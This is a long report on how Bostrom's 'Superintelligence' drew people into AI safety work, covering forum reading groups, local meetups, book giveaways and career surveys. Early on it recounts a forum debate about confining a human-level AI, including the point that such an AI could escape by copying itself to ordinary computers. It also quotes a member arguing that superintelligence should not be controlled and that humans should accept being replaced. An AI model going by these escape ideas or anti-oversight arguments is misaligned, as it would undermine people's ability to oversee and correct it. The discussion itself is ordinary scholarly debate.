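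Confinement came up in the same thread, three months before the group reached Bostrom's discussion of it. NxGenSentience asked why people could not build the first human-level AIs on chips with fixed programs and no network connection, and monitor them through a one-way link. NxGenSentience suggested that progress could then stop at human level until researchers had made more powerful systems safe. A member called leplen replied that anyone who could build such a machine would probably understand it well enough to go beyond human level, and so would the machine. NxGenSentience accepted this but thought people would notice an AI trying to take over a chip factory and could step in. Leplen answered that an AI would not need a factory, because it could write a copy of itself to run on ordinary computers.

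Sebastian_Hagen raised a different objection: even if the plan worked, countries and companies would keep seeking an economic or military advantage, so somebody would go past human level unless the whole world agreed to wait. This seems the strongest of the replies, because it does not depend on how clever the confined machine is. The exchange also suggests that a newcomer like NxGenSentience could do things in the group that a book did not allow, such as propose a solution, defend it, and hear from people who had thought about the problem for longer.

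Members also disagreed about what games revealed about AI. Goel said that AI was good only at games in which the players can see everything and nothing is random, and bad at games such as *Civilization*, in which players build up rival empires. Christiano asked for an example of a game with hidden information where AI was still far behind. He said that programs could already win at bridge and poker, and would probably be far better than people at *Civilization* if researchers gave it the same attention. Kaj Sotala mentioned that after a few months' work, a student team's program had beaten a strong European player at the strategy game *StarCraft*. But lackofcheese pointed out that in organised matches the best *StarCraft* programs still lost every game to the human player, and that poker programs could not yet handle games with more players or exploit weak opponents.

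In this discussion, Scott Messick proposed the board game Arimaa as a better test because its inventor had designed it to be easy for people and hard for computers. Messick said that computers were nowhere close to beating the best human players. The next spring, someone replied in the same thread that a program had just beaten them.

Goetz and NxGenSentience, two of the more committed members of the first thread, rejected the book's aim of controlling AI. Goetz wrote: "Superintelligence must not be tamed. It must be socialized." He compared MIRI's plans to forcing a modern person to hold only nineteenth-century American moral views, and thought that humans should want better beings to replace them. He also argued that keeping AIs under control would mean watching every human forever, since one sympathiser could set an AI free. NxGenSentience agreed with virtually all of this.

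Goetz's comparison is unfair to Bostrom, who spends much of chapter 13 on ways to avoid fixing today's values in place. When the group reached that chapter in week 23, members argued about whether moral progress was real. One said that any society would believe it had progressed, so if one moved from A to B and another from B to A, both would feel they had improved. Another replied that if everyone was better off at B but people could not cooperate well enough to stay there, they might end up at A and rightly say that they had fallen. The answer matters for extrapolated volition, because if people approve of whatever values they end up with, their future approval is a poor reason to give those values to a machine.

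Brundage's commentary in *Superintelligence 28* was about strategy. He argued that many of Bostrom's proposals, such as a highly secretive international project, make sense only if AI is easy to improve once it reaches a certain level. He thought the race model was too simple, because companies might invest in safety for selfish reasons if customers rewarded it or if their systems worked closely with people over a long time. He also wanted strategists to stop treating AI as one thing, since researchers could choose which kinds to develop.

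One reader was not persuaded by this, and replied that if incentives already favoured safety, people concerned about AI had less to do. The reader thought they should concentrate on areas where the incentives were bad, because effort was worth most there. This is reasonable advice about where to work, but it does not answer Brundage's main point, that Bostrom might be wrong about where the incentives were bad, and somebody has to find that out before deciding what to work on.

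A software developer in the same thread disliked the idea of an international project for a more practical reason. The developer thought that small teams of excellent programmers who know each other well write the best software, and that large collaborations run late and produce bugs. The developer preferred one core team, with outside teams checking its work and earning prestige for every fault they found. The developer also suggested that people worried about AI safety should immediately start a company to write safety-critical AI software, perhaps for killer drones, so that an experienced team would be ready later. This was one of the few specific career proposals in the last two threads, and it had little to do with the book's recommendations.

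For the final week, Grace chose an opponent of AI safety work, Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng had told the journalist Alexis Madrigal that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might become serious problems in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on either yet, and he was more worried about jobs.

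One member replied in *Superintelligence 29* that Ng had a point about technical work, since human-level AI would probably need ideas that nobody had yet. But the member argued that an overcrowded Mars would be easy to see coming, while the moment when technical work on AI safety became possible might not be obvious and might come too late. The member suggested offering sceptical researchers a compromise in which they could agree that the work was not urgent today and name in advance the test result or shift in expert opinion that would make it urgent. The researchers would give up little by accepting, but the member expected them to refuse if they thought dangerous AI was too strange ever to happen.

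### What members said about the group

Grace asked for feedback in the first thread and got mostly practical suggestions. Kgalias wanted a better time for Europeans, since 6 p.m. in California was the middle of the night for them. Grace suggested that they agree on their own starting time, and kept posting in the Californian evening. Another member wanted to work through every reference in the book; chapter 1 alone has 84. Liso proposed a wiki where members could collect the book's mistakes and help improve it, but Grace said MIRI would not organise one soon.

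MIRI had planned to turn Grace's notes into a final reading guide, including members' comments with their permission. It is unclear whether MIRI ever finished one. In her last post, Grace still sent readers to MIRI's guide for the schedule and remarked that it showed a "mysterious 30th section".

With a week left, she asked in *Superintelligence 28* what else people wanted to do before the group ended. One member wanted to read others' broader impressions of what Bostrom got right and what he had missed. Another wanted to discuss humanity's relationship with nature and the cosmos, saying that most of the group's topics seemed minor by comparison. The closing comments a week later were mostly grateful, and one member planned to return often to reread the posts and follow the links. Another commenter gave a more mixed review, calling the concept of the group "great fantastic delirious" but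 saying that the book got lost in a maze of logic and that people would never build AI, because human brains are quantum processors.

In her first thread, Grace also asked whether the week's reading had changed anyone's mind. Larks called it slightly damning that nobody had answered, though he noted that much of the chapter would be old material for LessWrong members. He then went back through the chapter and found three small changes in his own views, such as realising how badly early AI programs had suffered from the huge number of possibilities they had to search. Goetz said the chapter contained nothing new for him. The first chapter is mostly history, so it was unlikely to convert anybody. But in the final week Grace asked the same question about the whole book, and no comment in *Superintelligence 29* describes a change of view about AI risk.

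That silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because only a few people were still commenting and a convert might have had no reason to say so. She also asked whether members were concerned about AI risk and did anything about it, and the replies to that question are more informative. One person gave part of their income to MIRI. Another was an artist who had spent most of the previous three years trying to get people to talk about the danger, so they had started about two years before the book came out.

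## University and effective-altruist reading groups

Local groups could have reached people whom Grace's threads missed. A student might come to a meeting out of curiosity and leave knowing several people who cared about AI risk. Some groups did read *Superintelligence* together, but public records are sparse, and most are announcements with a time and a room but no information about what attendees went on to do.

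### Groups that met over the book

The fullest account comes from Vienna, where Marko Thiel summarised the whole book for a rationality meetup on 27 September 2014. Twenty people came, many of them new, according to *Review about the Rationality Meetup in Vienna on 27.09.2014* (2014). Thiel said at the start that he would skip ethics because otherwise he would never finish. The notes cover the routes to superintelligence, the crossover and the stages of an AI takeover, but mention the control problem and the choice of a machine's values only in a list of other topics. The newcomers probably heard much more about how machines might overtake people than about what anyone could do about it.

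One person asked whether a superintelligence would have to be self-aware, and another asked whether anyone had tried to breed a dog as intelligent as a human. In the evening the group talked about daily routines and how long they slept, and they planned to discuss personal goals at the next meeting. Anyone worried by the talk could come back for similar discussions, but nothing in the account suggests a path from the group to work on AI.

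A group in Stockholm read the book more slowly. *Meetup : Superintellignce chapter 2* (2017) is an invitation to a meeting on 17 March 2017 at KTH, a technical university. The organisers promised a 30-minute summary of one chapter (chapter 2 according to the title, but chapter 1 according to the text), followed by open discussion and often dinner. They planned to meet about every two weeks. At that rate, the book's 15 chapters would take seven months, about as long as Grace's group took, but it is unclear whether they finished.

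Someone from another group, which met on Skype, replied with advice. The Skype group had followed the "Ambitious" plan in MIRI's reading guide and had got at least as far as chapter 9, which the guide split into two meetings. Søren Elverlin hosted the group, which kept meeting after it was done with the book. Judging from the dates in *AI safety reading group*, members were meeting weekly to discuss papers by early 2017. Elverlin published slides and presented each paper, so people could join without having read it.

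Other groups had little connection with AI safety. The City University of New York set the book for a two-hour seminar on 24 September 2015, as CUNY's *Seminar Meeting* (2015) records, along with a second book, *The Techno-Human Condition*, and an optional paper and video by the philosopher David Chalmers. Triangle UXPA, an association of people who design and test how products work for their users, also invited its members to discuss *Superintelligence*. Meetings like these were more likely than a rationality meetup to give people their first contact with AI risk, but less likely to lead to further involvement, since the other attendees were unlikely to work on it.

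### What universities did

Harvard's student effective altruism group hosted Bostrom on 4 September 2014, the day after the American edition came out. *Meetup : Nick Bostrom Talk on Superintelligence* (2014) advertised the talk to LessWrong readers around Boston, although it was not one of their own meetups. The event was a lecture with questions rather than a reading group, and people could attend without having read the book. Its timing, so soon after publication, is some evidence of enthusiasm among the organisers.

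Most of the other university records are of courses and seminars on related subjects. In spring 2015, according to Open Philanthropy (2015), Ajeya Cotra and Oliver Habryka taught a student-led course on effective altruism at Berkeley, in which the students decided each week which of two charities should get $20. At Oxford, Greaves (2017), in *Foundational issues in effective altruism*, strongly recommended that students first read *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to the movement. The University of Cambridge had a weekly seminar on AI safety, the *Engineering Safe AI seminar group*, but its organisers chose technical papers from OpenAI, DeepMind and academia, and hoped the meetings would lead to research collaborations.

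A second Harvard group, *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), spent four meetings on self-driving cars and the scores that courts use to predict reoffending, rather than on Bostrom's question. Only its introduction mentioned that Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking saw AI as an existential threat, and it added that autonomous systems raised pressing questions "whether or not that's true".

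These records are too few to show how common the book was in student groups. Grace's is the only reading group among the nine posts on the EA Forum's page about *Superintelligence*. That is only weak evidence that local groups were rare, because groups often organised themselves elsewhere, as the Vienna group did when it voted on its dates on Facebook. Even if every group on record had been as large as Vienna's, their members would have been a tiny share of the book's readers, given the 250,000 sales reported in Oxford's case study.

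### Guides and free copies

An organiser who wanted to run a group on the book had MIRI's reading guide and the notes in Grace's threads, but little general advice on running a reading group. Risto Uuk, who ran EA Estonia, couldn't find a comprehensive guide to reading groups in the movement, so he drafted one. He recommended six to ten members, meetings of an hour to an hour and a half, and a moderator who prepares open questions without dominating the discussion. His worked example gives quotations and questions for each chapter of *Doing Good Better*, rather than *Superintelligence*.

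Groups also introduced people to the book by giving away free copies. In *Should EA buy distribution rights for foundational books*, Cullen O'Keefe, a former student organiser, listed *Superintelligence* among five books he considered foundational to effective altruism. He recalled that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local groups, had gladly paid for some physical copies for his group. EA London gave away *Superintelligence* and four other titles at its events and thought this increased engagement. However, it apparently had no comparison group, and the recipients had already chosen to come to an EA event.

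At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, organisers gave out nearly all of their 50 or so books at one student fair. They tried to match books to degrees, giving *Superintelligence* to computer science students and *Poor Economics* to economics students. This was sensible, since the computer science students were best placed to do technical work. The organisers called the giveaway a success because it made their stall more interesting and new members were grateful, but this doesn't show that anyone read *Superintelligence*.

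The best figures on book giveaways are for books other than *Superintelligence*. Whittington, Low and Allis began giving away *Doing Good Better* in New Zealand in September 2016 and asked recipients to fill in a survey. At conferences, perhaps 30–50% of people accepted a copy, depending on the event, though not all of them will have read it. Low's programme later gave away more than 900 copies, by which time she worried that it was less effective than the organisers had first thought. When 80,000 Hours posted copies of *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, 15% of recipients reported a month later that they had finished it, and about 7% reported that they had read at least half. *Superintelligence* is a harder book, so its completion rate was probably no better.

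Organisers disagreed about whether giving away books was worthwhile. One estimated that a free book had a 20% chance of getting someone to spend ten hours on the movement's ideas, while a newsletter signup had perhaps a 5% chance of getting them to spend 40, an average of two hours per person in both cases. Someone who worked on a newsletter replied that fewer than 10% of people would finish a free book, and that a book without follow-up might be worth almost nothing. He cited South Korea, where *Doing Good Better* had excellent press and sold about 30,000 copies, but he had never heard of anyone there becoming a key figure in the movement as a result.

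This is one person's impression, and he might not have heard of such people if they worked in Korean. But it's the closest thing to a test of how the book did without groups, because South Korea had hardly any effective altruist organisations for a keen reader to join. If he is right that people rarely commit themselves without many conversations, *Superintelligence* would have recruited best where readers had someone to talk to.

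### What a group adds to a book

The online group gave newcomers better access to experts than most local groups did. A newcomer to Grace's first thread could get an answer from Christiano or Muehlhauser, whereas one in Vienna had to rely on whichever member had read the book. The online group read at about the same pace as the Stockholm group, and Grace had planned to discuss questions "at many levels of expertise". But a pseudonymous commenter could drop out unnoticed. In Stockholm the members ate together, and an organiser could ask someone who had seemed interested to give the next summary.

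Elverlin's group eventually had both advantages. According to *AISafety.com Reading Group*, each meeting began with introductions and small talk, followed by a 20-minute summary, discussion and a decision about what to read next. The guests listed in *AI Safety Reading Group* included the alignment researchers Christiano and Rohin Shah, and the economist Robin Hanson, who has long argued against the kind of fast takeoff Bostrom described. Someone who had joined to read a book could therefore end up questioning the people whose research they might want to work on. Nobody seems to have recorded how many members went on to work on such research.

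Some later groups asked members to act as well as read. Columbia University Effective Altruism let members drop out after two weeks of an eight-week reading group, and asked those who stayed to take a concrete step towards contributing to the field. Bostrom's last chapter is much less specific about what readers should do.

If the book and the group both matter, there may be no correct way to divide the credit between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of every 100 people who only read the book goes on to work on AI safety, compared with two of every 100 who only join a group and ten of every 100 who do both. Without the book, two of those last 100 people would have entered the field instead of ten, a difference of eight. Without the group, one would have, a difference of nine. Both figures are right, but they add up to 17 because most of the ten people are counted in both.

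Real groups are harder to judge, because people who join a discussion of a book on AI risk were more likely to enter the field anyway. Uuk suggested asking members how much the discussion had changed their beliefs and whether it had given them ideas to act on. Those questions are useful for an organiser, but members answer them after both reading and discussing the book, which makes the two effects hard to separate. A better design would ask for members' views before they read the book, after they finish it, and again after the meetings.

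One later group's notes show why the reasons for a change of view also matter. Longshot AI's *Discussion notes If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* covers a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. One member called the book an "eye opener". Another thought about alignment less afterwards and saw more problems with the argument. Elverlin, another participant, became slightly more pessimistic, but because of the book's hostile reception, including from effective altruists. If a survey had asked only whether members had become more worried, Elverlin's answer would have looked like an effect of the book's argument.

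### What newcomers read instead

From about 2021, newcomers could take AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course of weekly readings and discussions. One participant wrote afterwards that they knew the vocabulary and the main threat scenarios, and felt more confident asking questions of people who knew more. They also thought some weeks were too technical for someone still deciding whether AI was dangerous, and wanted more arguments against the classic case for AI risk. They had heard that a group at Stanford had added some to its readings. *Superintelligence* contains so little machine learning that it has almost the opposite weakness to the course's technical weeks.

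Student groups now teach the technical work. By July 2025, HAIST, Harvard's AI safety group, was running a semester-long introduction to topics such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), learning from human feedback, and tests for dangerous capabilities. It also had an introductory group on policy. OAISI, in Oxford, offers a machine learning bootcamp, weekly dinners where researchers discuss new results, and one-to-one conversations about how to get involved. A student at either university can now go from first interest to research training within the group, which was impossible in 2014.

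Strategy, the other half of Bostrom's subject, also has courses. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, published an AI safety strategy curriculum on 7 March 2024 and a second version on 7 October. LessWrong's index of reading groups lists both.

In groups that still read whole books, newer titles have taken over much of *Superintelligence*'s role as an introduction. EA Leipzig ran an eight-week group on *The Precipice*, which covers AI alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pandemics. In October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism suggested nine books for groups to share, including *The Precipice* and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, a book about machine learning and human values, but not *Superintelligence*. An organiser at Macquarie University in Sydney still included Bostrom's book among eight titles for the university library in 2022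 or later, but described *Doing Good Better*, *The Precipice* and *The Scout Mindset* as the core introductions.

Organisers have seldom explained these choices in public. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave no reasons for its nine titles. Oxford's student organisers wrote up their approach in *Establishing Oxford’s AI Safety Student Group*, but then made the linked document private. One person giving away Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable* explained in *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee* that people new to AI especially needed to read it. Another organiser argued that *Doing Good Better* and *The Precipice* had a record of drawing capable people into the movement, and expected them to be over ten times as valuable as many other titles.

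The most likely reasons for dropping *Superintelligence* are its age and difficulty. Much of what HAIST teaches is research from after 2014, and organisers have an incentive to keep readings short so that newcomers finish them before they come. *A semester long course in EA* set a 5,000-word magazine article for the first class and reassured students that it wasn't too long.

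## Surveys of how people entered the field

Because surveys cover people already working in the field, they can link the book to careers, which reading group records cannot do. Open Philanthropy ran the most detailed one in 2020. Bostrom's writing was among the top seven influences across its measures, but few respondents had first come across the ideas through him. This suggests that he mostly persuaded people who had already heard something related, though the survey counted all his work together and covered more than AI safety.

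### Who answered the 2020 survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future. It invited 242 people and 217 replied. Advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity suggested most of the invitees, choosing people whose careers they expected to do an unusual amount of good. The rough test was whether an adviser would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field.

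The respondents were young and highly educated. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one. Some worked on AI, and others on government policy, global priorities research, or building the effective altruism movement. Many had not settled on a field. Someone Bostrom had persuaded to work on engineered pandemics would therefore count as much in the results as someone who went into AI safety.

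Open Philanthropy wanted recent entrants, so it asked for people who had come to its advisers' attention since mid-2017, but most of them had been around for longer. The median respondent had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, and Rose thinks most of the influences they described took effect between 2015 and 2018. That period favours *Superintelligence*, which was then new and had few competitors. People who entered in 2010 or 2023 would probably have given it less credit.

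The survey also reached only people who had stayed in the field, so it would have missed Hanna at her insurance company and anyone who found the book so far-fetched that they avoided the subject afterwards. The results can show how much successful entrants credited Bostrom, but not what share of his readers entered the field or how many he put off.

### Four measures of influence

Respondents first described in their own words what had increased the good they expected to do. They then saw a list of 34 influences, made up of organisations, written works, and places for discussion such as forums and local groups. Rose used the answers to build four measures.

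| Measure | What respondents did | What Rose counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions | Described important people, events and influences in their own words | The share of respondents who mentioned an influence at all |
| Top factors | Chose the four most important things from their own answers | An influence's share of all 867 choices |
| Impact points | Rated each of the 34 listed influences | An influence's share of all points |
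| Top influences | Named the three listed influences that had helped them most | An influence's share of all choices |

An answer of "slightly helped" was worth 1 impact point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10. The matching answers for hindering were worth −1, −3 and −10. When respondents gave more than one answer about the same influence, Rose took the average. Someone who answered both "slightly hindered" and "helped" gave the influence (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point, the same as someone who answered only "slightly helped".

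The scale gives heavy weight to large effects, even on a few people. A book that helped five people a lot would score 50 points, slightly more than one that helped 16 people (48 points). Respondents could choose "helped a lot" for at most three influences, so enthusiastic respondents couldn't give that rating to everything.

Rose also calculated a version of each measure that weighted respondents by how much good Open Philanthropy's advisers guessed their careers would do. One respondent with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with a weight of 50. These guesses were very uncertain. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights, because they had had more time to do something impressive.

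The results depended a lot on whether respondents chose from the list or answered in their own words. Open Philanthropy came first or second on the two measures that used the list, but 13th or 15th on the two that relied on people's own words. Local effective altruism groups came first or joint first in people's own words, but fourth or seventh with the list. Rose also checked 50 respondents in detail and found that about 20% had contradicted themselves, because they had named one influence among their top factors but chosen another over it from the list.

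Rose suspects that when people see a name on a list, they sometimes report whether they like it instead of whether it helped them, because liking is easier to judge. The same could happen with a famous author. But a list can also remind people of real influences they had forgotten, so Rose recommends giving the four measures about equal weight. The evidence for an influence is stronger if it does well on several measures than if it tops only one.

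The four measures are only indirect evidence of what brought people into the field, because respondents were judging what had increased the good they could do. That might include a paper that improved their research years after they started. OpenAI did well on the weighted measures partly because its employees got high weights and credited their employer. Some of Bostrom's score could likewise come from people who were already working on AI safety when they read his work.

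### How Bostrom's works did

Rose names seven influences that did well across many versions of the measures, without ranking them:

- the careers adviser 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism
- local and university effective altruism groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)
- Bostrom's works
- Yudkowsky's works
- the works of Peter Singer, a moral philosopher whose arguments about helping people in poverty shaped effective altruism.

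OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, formed a second group that did about as well on some measures but worse on others. Bostrom's writing therefore had a more consistent record among these respondents than LessWrong, where many people discussed it. However, LessWrong's score excluded Yudkowsky's essays if respondents followed the instructions.

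This is the best survey evidence that Bostrom's writing mattered to people's careers, but respondents gave a single rating to "Bostrom's works", which include more than a decade of writing about humanity's future before *Superintelligence*. The book was his best-known work during the years that dominate the survey, so it probably accounts for much of the rating, but the published results don't show how much.

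FHI had a separate entry, although Bostrom ran it and wrote the book there. Someone who read *Superintelligence* and later took a job at the institute might have credited either or both. Combining the two scores would better reflect Bostrom's total influence, but it would also include his colleagues' work and the value of having a job in the field.

Credit was spread widely. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area, had thought a few efforts might prove more than 100 times as influential as the others. The most successful influence on the list got only about 40 times as many impact points as the least successful, and none, including Bostrom's works, got more than 10% of the total.

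Writing got 20–30% of the credit among the listed influences, compared with 60–70% for organisations and 10–20% for groups and forums. When Rose used only the top factors and included conversations and other direct contact with particular people, writing fell to about 15% and personal contact got 30%. The credit for writing was split among Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Singer and everyone else on the list, but Rose notes that some authors' works appeared to have had as much influence as whole organisations.

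These results are based on few people's answers. On the unweighted count of top factors, the Centre for Effective Altruism came third even though fewer than 16 respondents named it. Bostrom's rank on that count probably depends on about a dozen people at most. Rose argues that even five respondents are worth listening to, since there are few people like them and the survey reached a substantial fraction of them. That seems right for a grantmaker deciding what to support, but a dozen people are too few to show how common an experience was.

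Rose published only the ten highest scores for each measure, because ranking the rest publicly might have damaged organisations more than the evidence justified. Readers can therefore see that Bostrom's writing did well, but not how far ahead it was of the lower-scoring works.

### First contact came mostly from elsewhere

Rose separately asked how respondents had first learned about effective altruism and related ideas, then read each answer and sorted it by source. Personal contact was the most common source, at about 26%. The figure rises to 36% if it includes every case in which someone they knew played any part, such as a friend who recommended an essay.

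About 4% of respondents, roughly nine people, had first learned of the ideas in a class. All but one of the classes were at university and all but one were in philosophy, including Singer's course at Princeton, which introduced two of them to the ideas. Fewer people had started with Bostrom's work than with a class, which surprised Rose.

The order of classes and Bostrom could be due to chance. One commenter calculated a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 7.7% for classes, and the true share for Bostrom could easily lie in the same range. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Bostrom and personal contact, because far more of these people had started with a friend, partner or relative than with anything he wrote.

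The natural explanation is that *Superintelligence* was better at persuading people than at introducing them to the field. A 300-page book on superintelligence mostly attracts readers who already have some reason to pick it up. A friend or a philosophy class could give them that reason, and the book could then convince them to make a career of AI safety. These readers would report the friend or class as their first contact with the field and the book as something that helped a lot.

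But the first-contact result probably understates the book's role in introducing people to AI risk, partly because of timing. Half the respondents had heard of the ideas by 2015, and those who had heard by 2013 could not have first learned of them from a book published in July 2014. They might still have discovered Bostrom through his earlier papers, but few people outside philosophy and LessWrong read those.

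The question also covered a much wider set of ideas than AI safety, including doing as much good as possible with one's time and money, longtermism, and much of what people discussed on LessWrong. A respondent might have heard about giving to effective charities from a friend in 2013, then first read about dangerous AI in *Superintelligence* two years later. The book introduced her to AI risk, but Rose would correctly have recorded the friend. The survey cannot show how many respondents were like her.

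Some people found Bostrom without help from the effective altruism movement. Thirteen respondents, or 6%, said they had discovered two sets of ideas separately and only later learned they were connected, and one common pair was Bostrom and effective altruism. Rose thinks the real number was much higher, since the survey barely asked about it. In a few cases like these, Bostrom may have led readers to the subject, and the movement may have given them people to discuss it with.

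### Wait But Why as an indirect route

Some people who never read *Superintelligence* learned its argument from the popular blog *Wait But Why*. Its post on AI drew on Bostrom and on Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the Singularity. Open Philanthropy had left the blog off its list of 34, but a few respondents named it as important. Rose considered this the closest the survey came to finding an unexpected influence.

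*Wait But Why* was also fairly good at introducing people to the ideas. About half as many respondents had first learned of them from the blog as from Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Some of the blog's readers had started with its post about choosing a career, which linked to 80,000 Hours and drew little on Bostrom, rather than its post on AI.

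A survey can miss the book's influence on readers who did come through the AI post. They would name the blog if asked where they started, even though much of what persuaded them came from Bostrom. Crediting him with all of them would go too far, because the post also relied on Kurzweil and a good populariser might have found another source. A fair count would depend on whether the post would have been written, and would have been as convincing, without the book.

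Far more people encountered the book's ideas indirectly than through the book itself. Oxford claimed in its case study for REF 2021, the British research assessment, that media outlets had carried the ideas to more than seven million people online, or about 28 for each of the 250,000 copies sold. But many of them may have seen only a short video or article, and someone who spends five minutes on an argument is much less likely to change career over it than someone who finishes the book.

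People persuaded by the post did not always go straight into safety work. One researcher interviewed in *How to become an AI safety researcher*, discussed below, read the post as a mathematics student and became convinced that AI would be hugely important. He taught himself machine learning and took a job at IBM, but began to worry about AI's long-term effects only after attending the big AI conferences.

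### University groups in the 2020 survey

When respondents described their top factors in their own words, they named effective altruism groups more often than any other listed influence. Rose found that university groups accounted for 64% of all groups' impact points, or 76% after weighting answers by the expected value of respondents' careers.

Respondents mentioned 66 groups, but those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the points, or 53% after weighting. These four had had more time to influence people than many of the others, some of which started in 2016 or later. Some respondents had also founded or run the groups they praised, and organising a group was part of what drew them further in.

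Some of these groups gave away copies of the book, so they probably spread some of its influence. The survey is no better than the groups' own records at separating the book's effect from the groups' effect.

It also leaves out the groups that seem most likely to have read the book together. Rose excluded LessWrong and other rationality meetups from the figures for groups, and the Vienna meeting in September 2014 was such a meetup. The figures did include a few specialist groups, among them an AI safety reading group. The strong result for university groups is therefore evidence that students benefited from meeting others with similar interests, but only weak evidence about groups that read Bostrom.

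People could also enter the field without a strong local group. Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was one of the universities where Rose thought a group could achieve much more than it had. Yet adjusted for university size, its undergraduates were about twice as likely to be among the respondents as those of Oxford or Cambridge. Some may have found the field through books or online reading, though MIT's strength in computer science is an equally good explanation.

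### What the EA Surveys can add

The EA Survey is open to anyone involved in effective altruism, and its editions from 2018 to 2024 cover how people entered that movement rather than AI safety. The 2020 edition had about ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's survey. It collected much less detail about each person, since it took around 20 minutes to complete and Open Philanthropy's took perhaps three hours.

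In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, respondents most often named personal contact with effective altruists, 80,000 Hours, GiveWell and local groups, both as influences on their ability to do good and as important in getting them involved. Three of these could keep helping someone for years, which a book cannot do. GiveWell's place among them also shows that the survey extends well beyond AI, since most of GiveWell's recommendations concern global health and poverty.

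*Superintelligence* is hard to find in the answers to questions about first contact. In 2020 respondents chose one answer from a fixed list that grouped books with articles and blog posts, so someone who had started with Bostrom's book would have given the same answer as someone who had started with a magazine article about malaria nets. The book would show up only if the respondent also named it in a box for further details. Peter Singer was among the most common names in those comments when the analysts combined all references to him.

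LessWrong had its own survey category, so it is easier to track. In the 2018 survey, 26% of respondents who ranked AI as the world's top problem had first come through LessWrong, compared with 12% of all respondents. People from LessWrong were therefore about 2.2 times as likely as the average respondent to prioritise AI. Open Philanthropy's respondents, most of whom cared about the long-run future, were also somewhat more likely than EA Survey respondents to have come through LessWrong or *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

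This is evidence for a route that was older than the book and did not depend on it. But the forum also hosted the *Superintelligence* reading group and attracted people who had read the book first, so the 26% could include both kinds of people. About three-quarters of those who prioritised AI had come from somewhere else, and the book could have persuaded many of them later.

Differences between the surveys also show how quickly routes change. About 7% of respondents to the 2020 EA Survey had first heard of effective altruism on a podcast, compared with about 2% of respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey, most of whom had heard of it earlier. The figure was only 3% among EA Survey respondents who got involved before 2017. Much of the increase came from one 2020 interview with the philosopher William MacAskill on Sam Harris's podcast. A book could likewise have been a common route in 2015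 and a minor one by 2020, even if it remained just as persuasive.

### Surveys of AI safety researchers

A search that included surveys from 2025 and 2026 found none that asked AI safety researchers which text first drew them to the field, though one may exist. The closest substitute is *How to become an AI safety researcher*, which draws on interviews with eleven people, most of them technical researchers. Three said that *Superintelligence* had been particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three named material from 80,000 Hours.

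Three out of eleven is a high proportion for one book, but the interviewees were not a random sample. Even with a random sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 57%. The interviewees also became interested when *Superintelligence* was one of the main books on the subject. The article suggests that newer books, such as Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, may be better recommendations now.

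The three people's backgrounds fit the pattern in Open Philanthropy's survey. One had already read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, another had been interested in effective altruism since high school, and the third had become interested in utilitarianism through Singer. None of them needed Bostrom to introduce them to the wider set of ideas. But the book may well have been the first serious argument about AI risk that some of them read, and two of the three changed or narrowed their field of study after reading it.

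A smaller survey shows how easily an informal sample can mislead. Someone used the Slack workspace of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the introductory course, to find people who knew machine learning before they became interested in safety. Three people who met the criteria replied, and all three reportedly said that *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them. Another person contacted for the survey then pointed out that they had read and liked the book but had not mentioned it. That person may not have met the criteria, but including their answer would have changed the result from three out of three to three out of four.

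Larger surveys have mostly focused on what researchers believe or need. In August 2020, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 135 safety and governance researchers which kinds of catastrophe seemed most likely, and 75 replied. It attributed the original scenarios to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and said newer ones had since been added, but that concerns the history of the ideas rather than how the respondents encountered them. *Big Picture AI Safety* opened its 17 interviews by asking whether there would be human-level AI and what the first such system would look like. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* includes a survey of 61 people who took AGI Safety Fundamentals, most of whom planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship afterwards.

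Researchers do not always answer questions about AI risk freely. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one person recalled being uneasy about giving their real probabilities in a survey of researchers in August 2020. They had also noticed that they gave lower numbers in conversation with people who might find high ones off-putting. Questions about influences are probably less sensitive, but a researcher who wants to seem technically serious might still name a technical paper rather than a popular book or Harry Potter fan fiction.

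More recent work suggests that the book was a poor match for established machine learning researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. It also recounts Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with around 100 AI experts. Machine learning researchers preferred material by their peers, with more technical content and less philosophy. *Superintelligence* is a philosopher's book with very little machine learning in it, so it was more likely to attract students who had not yet specialised than established researchers.

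For people who entered after 2020, even the informal evidence points to other texts. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal for the organisation that runs LessWrong, quotes the alignment researcher John Wentworth on Yudkowsky's April 2022 "Death With Dignity" post. In it, Yudkowsky wrote as though humanity had very little chance of surviving advanced AI. Wentworth said he would not be surprised if most people who got into alignment over the next year had done so mainly because of the post. Many had told him they had not realised how bad things looked, or had assumed MIRI had the problem in hand.

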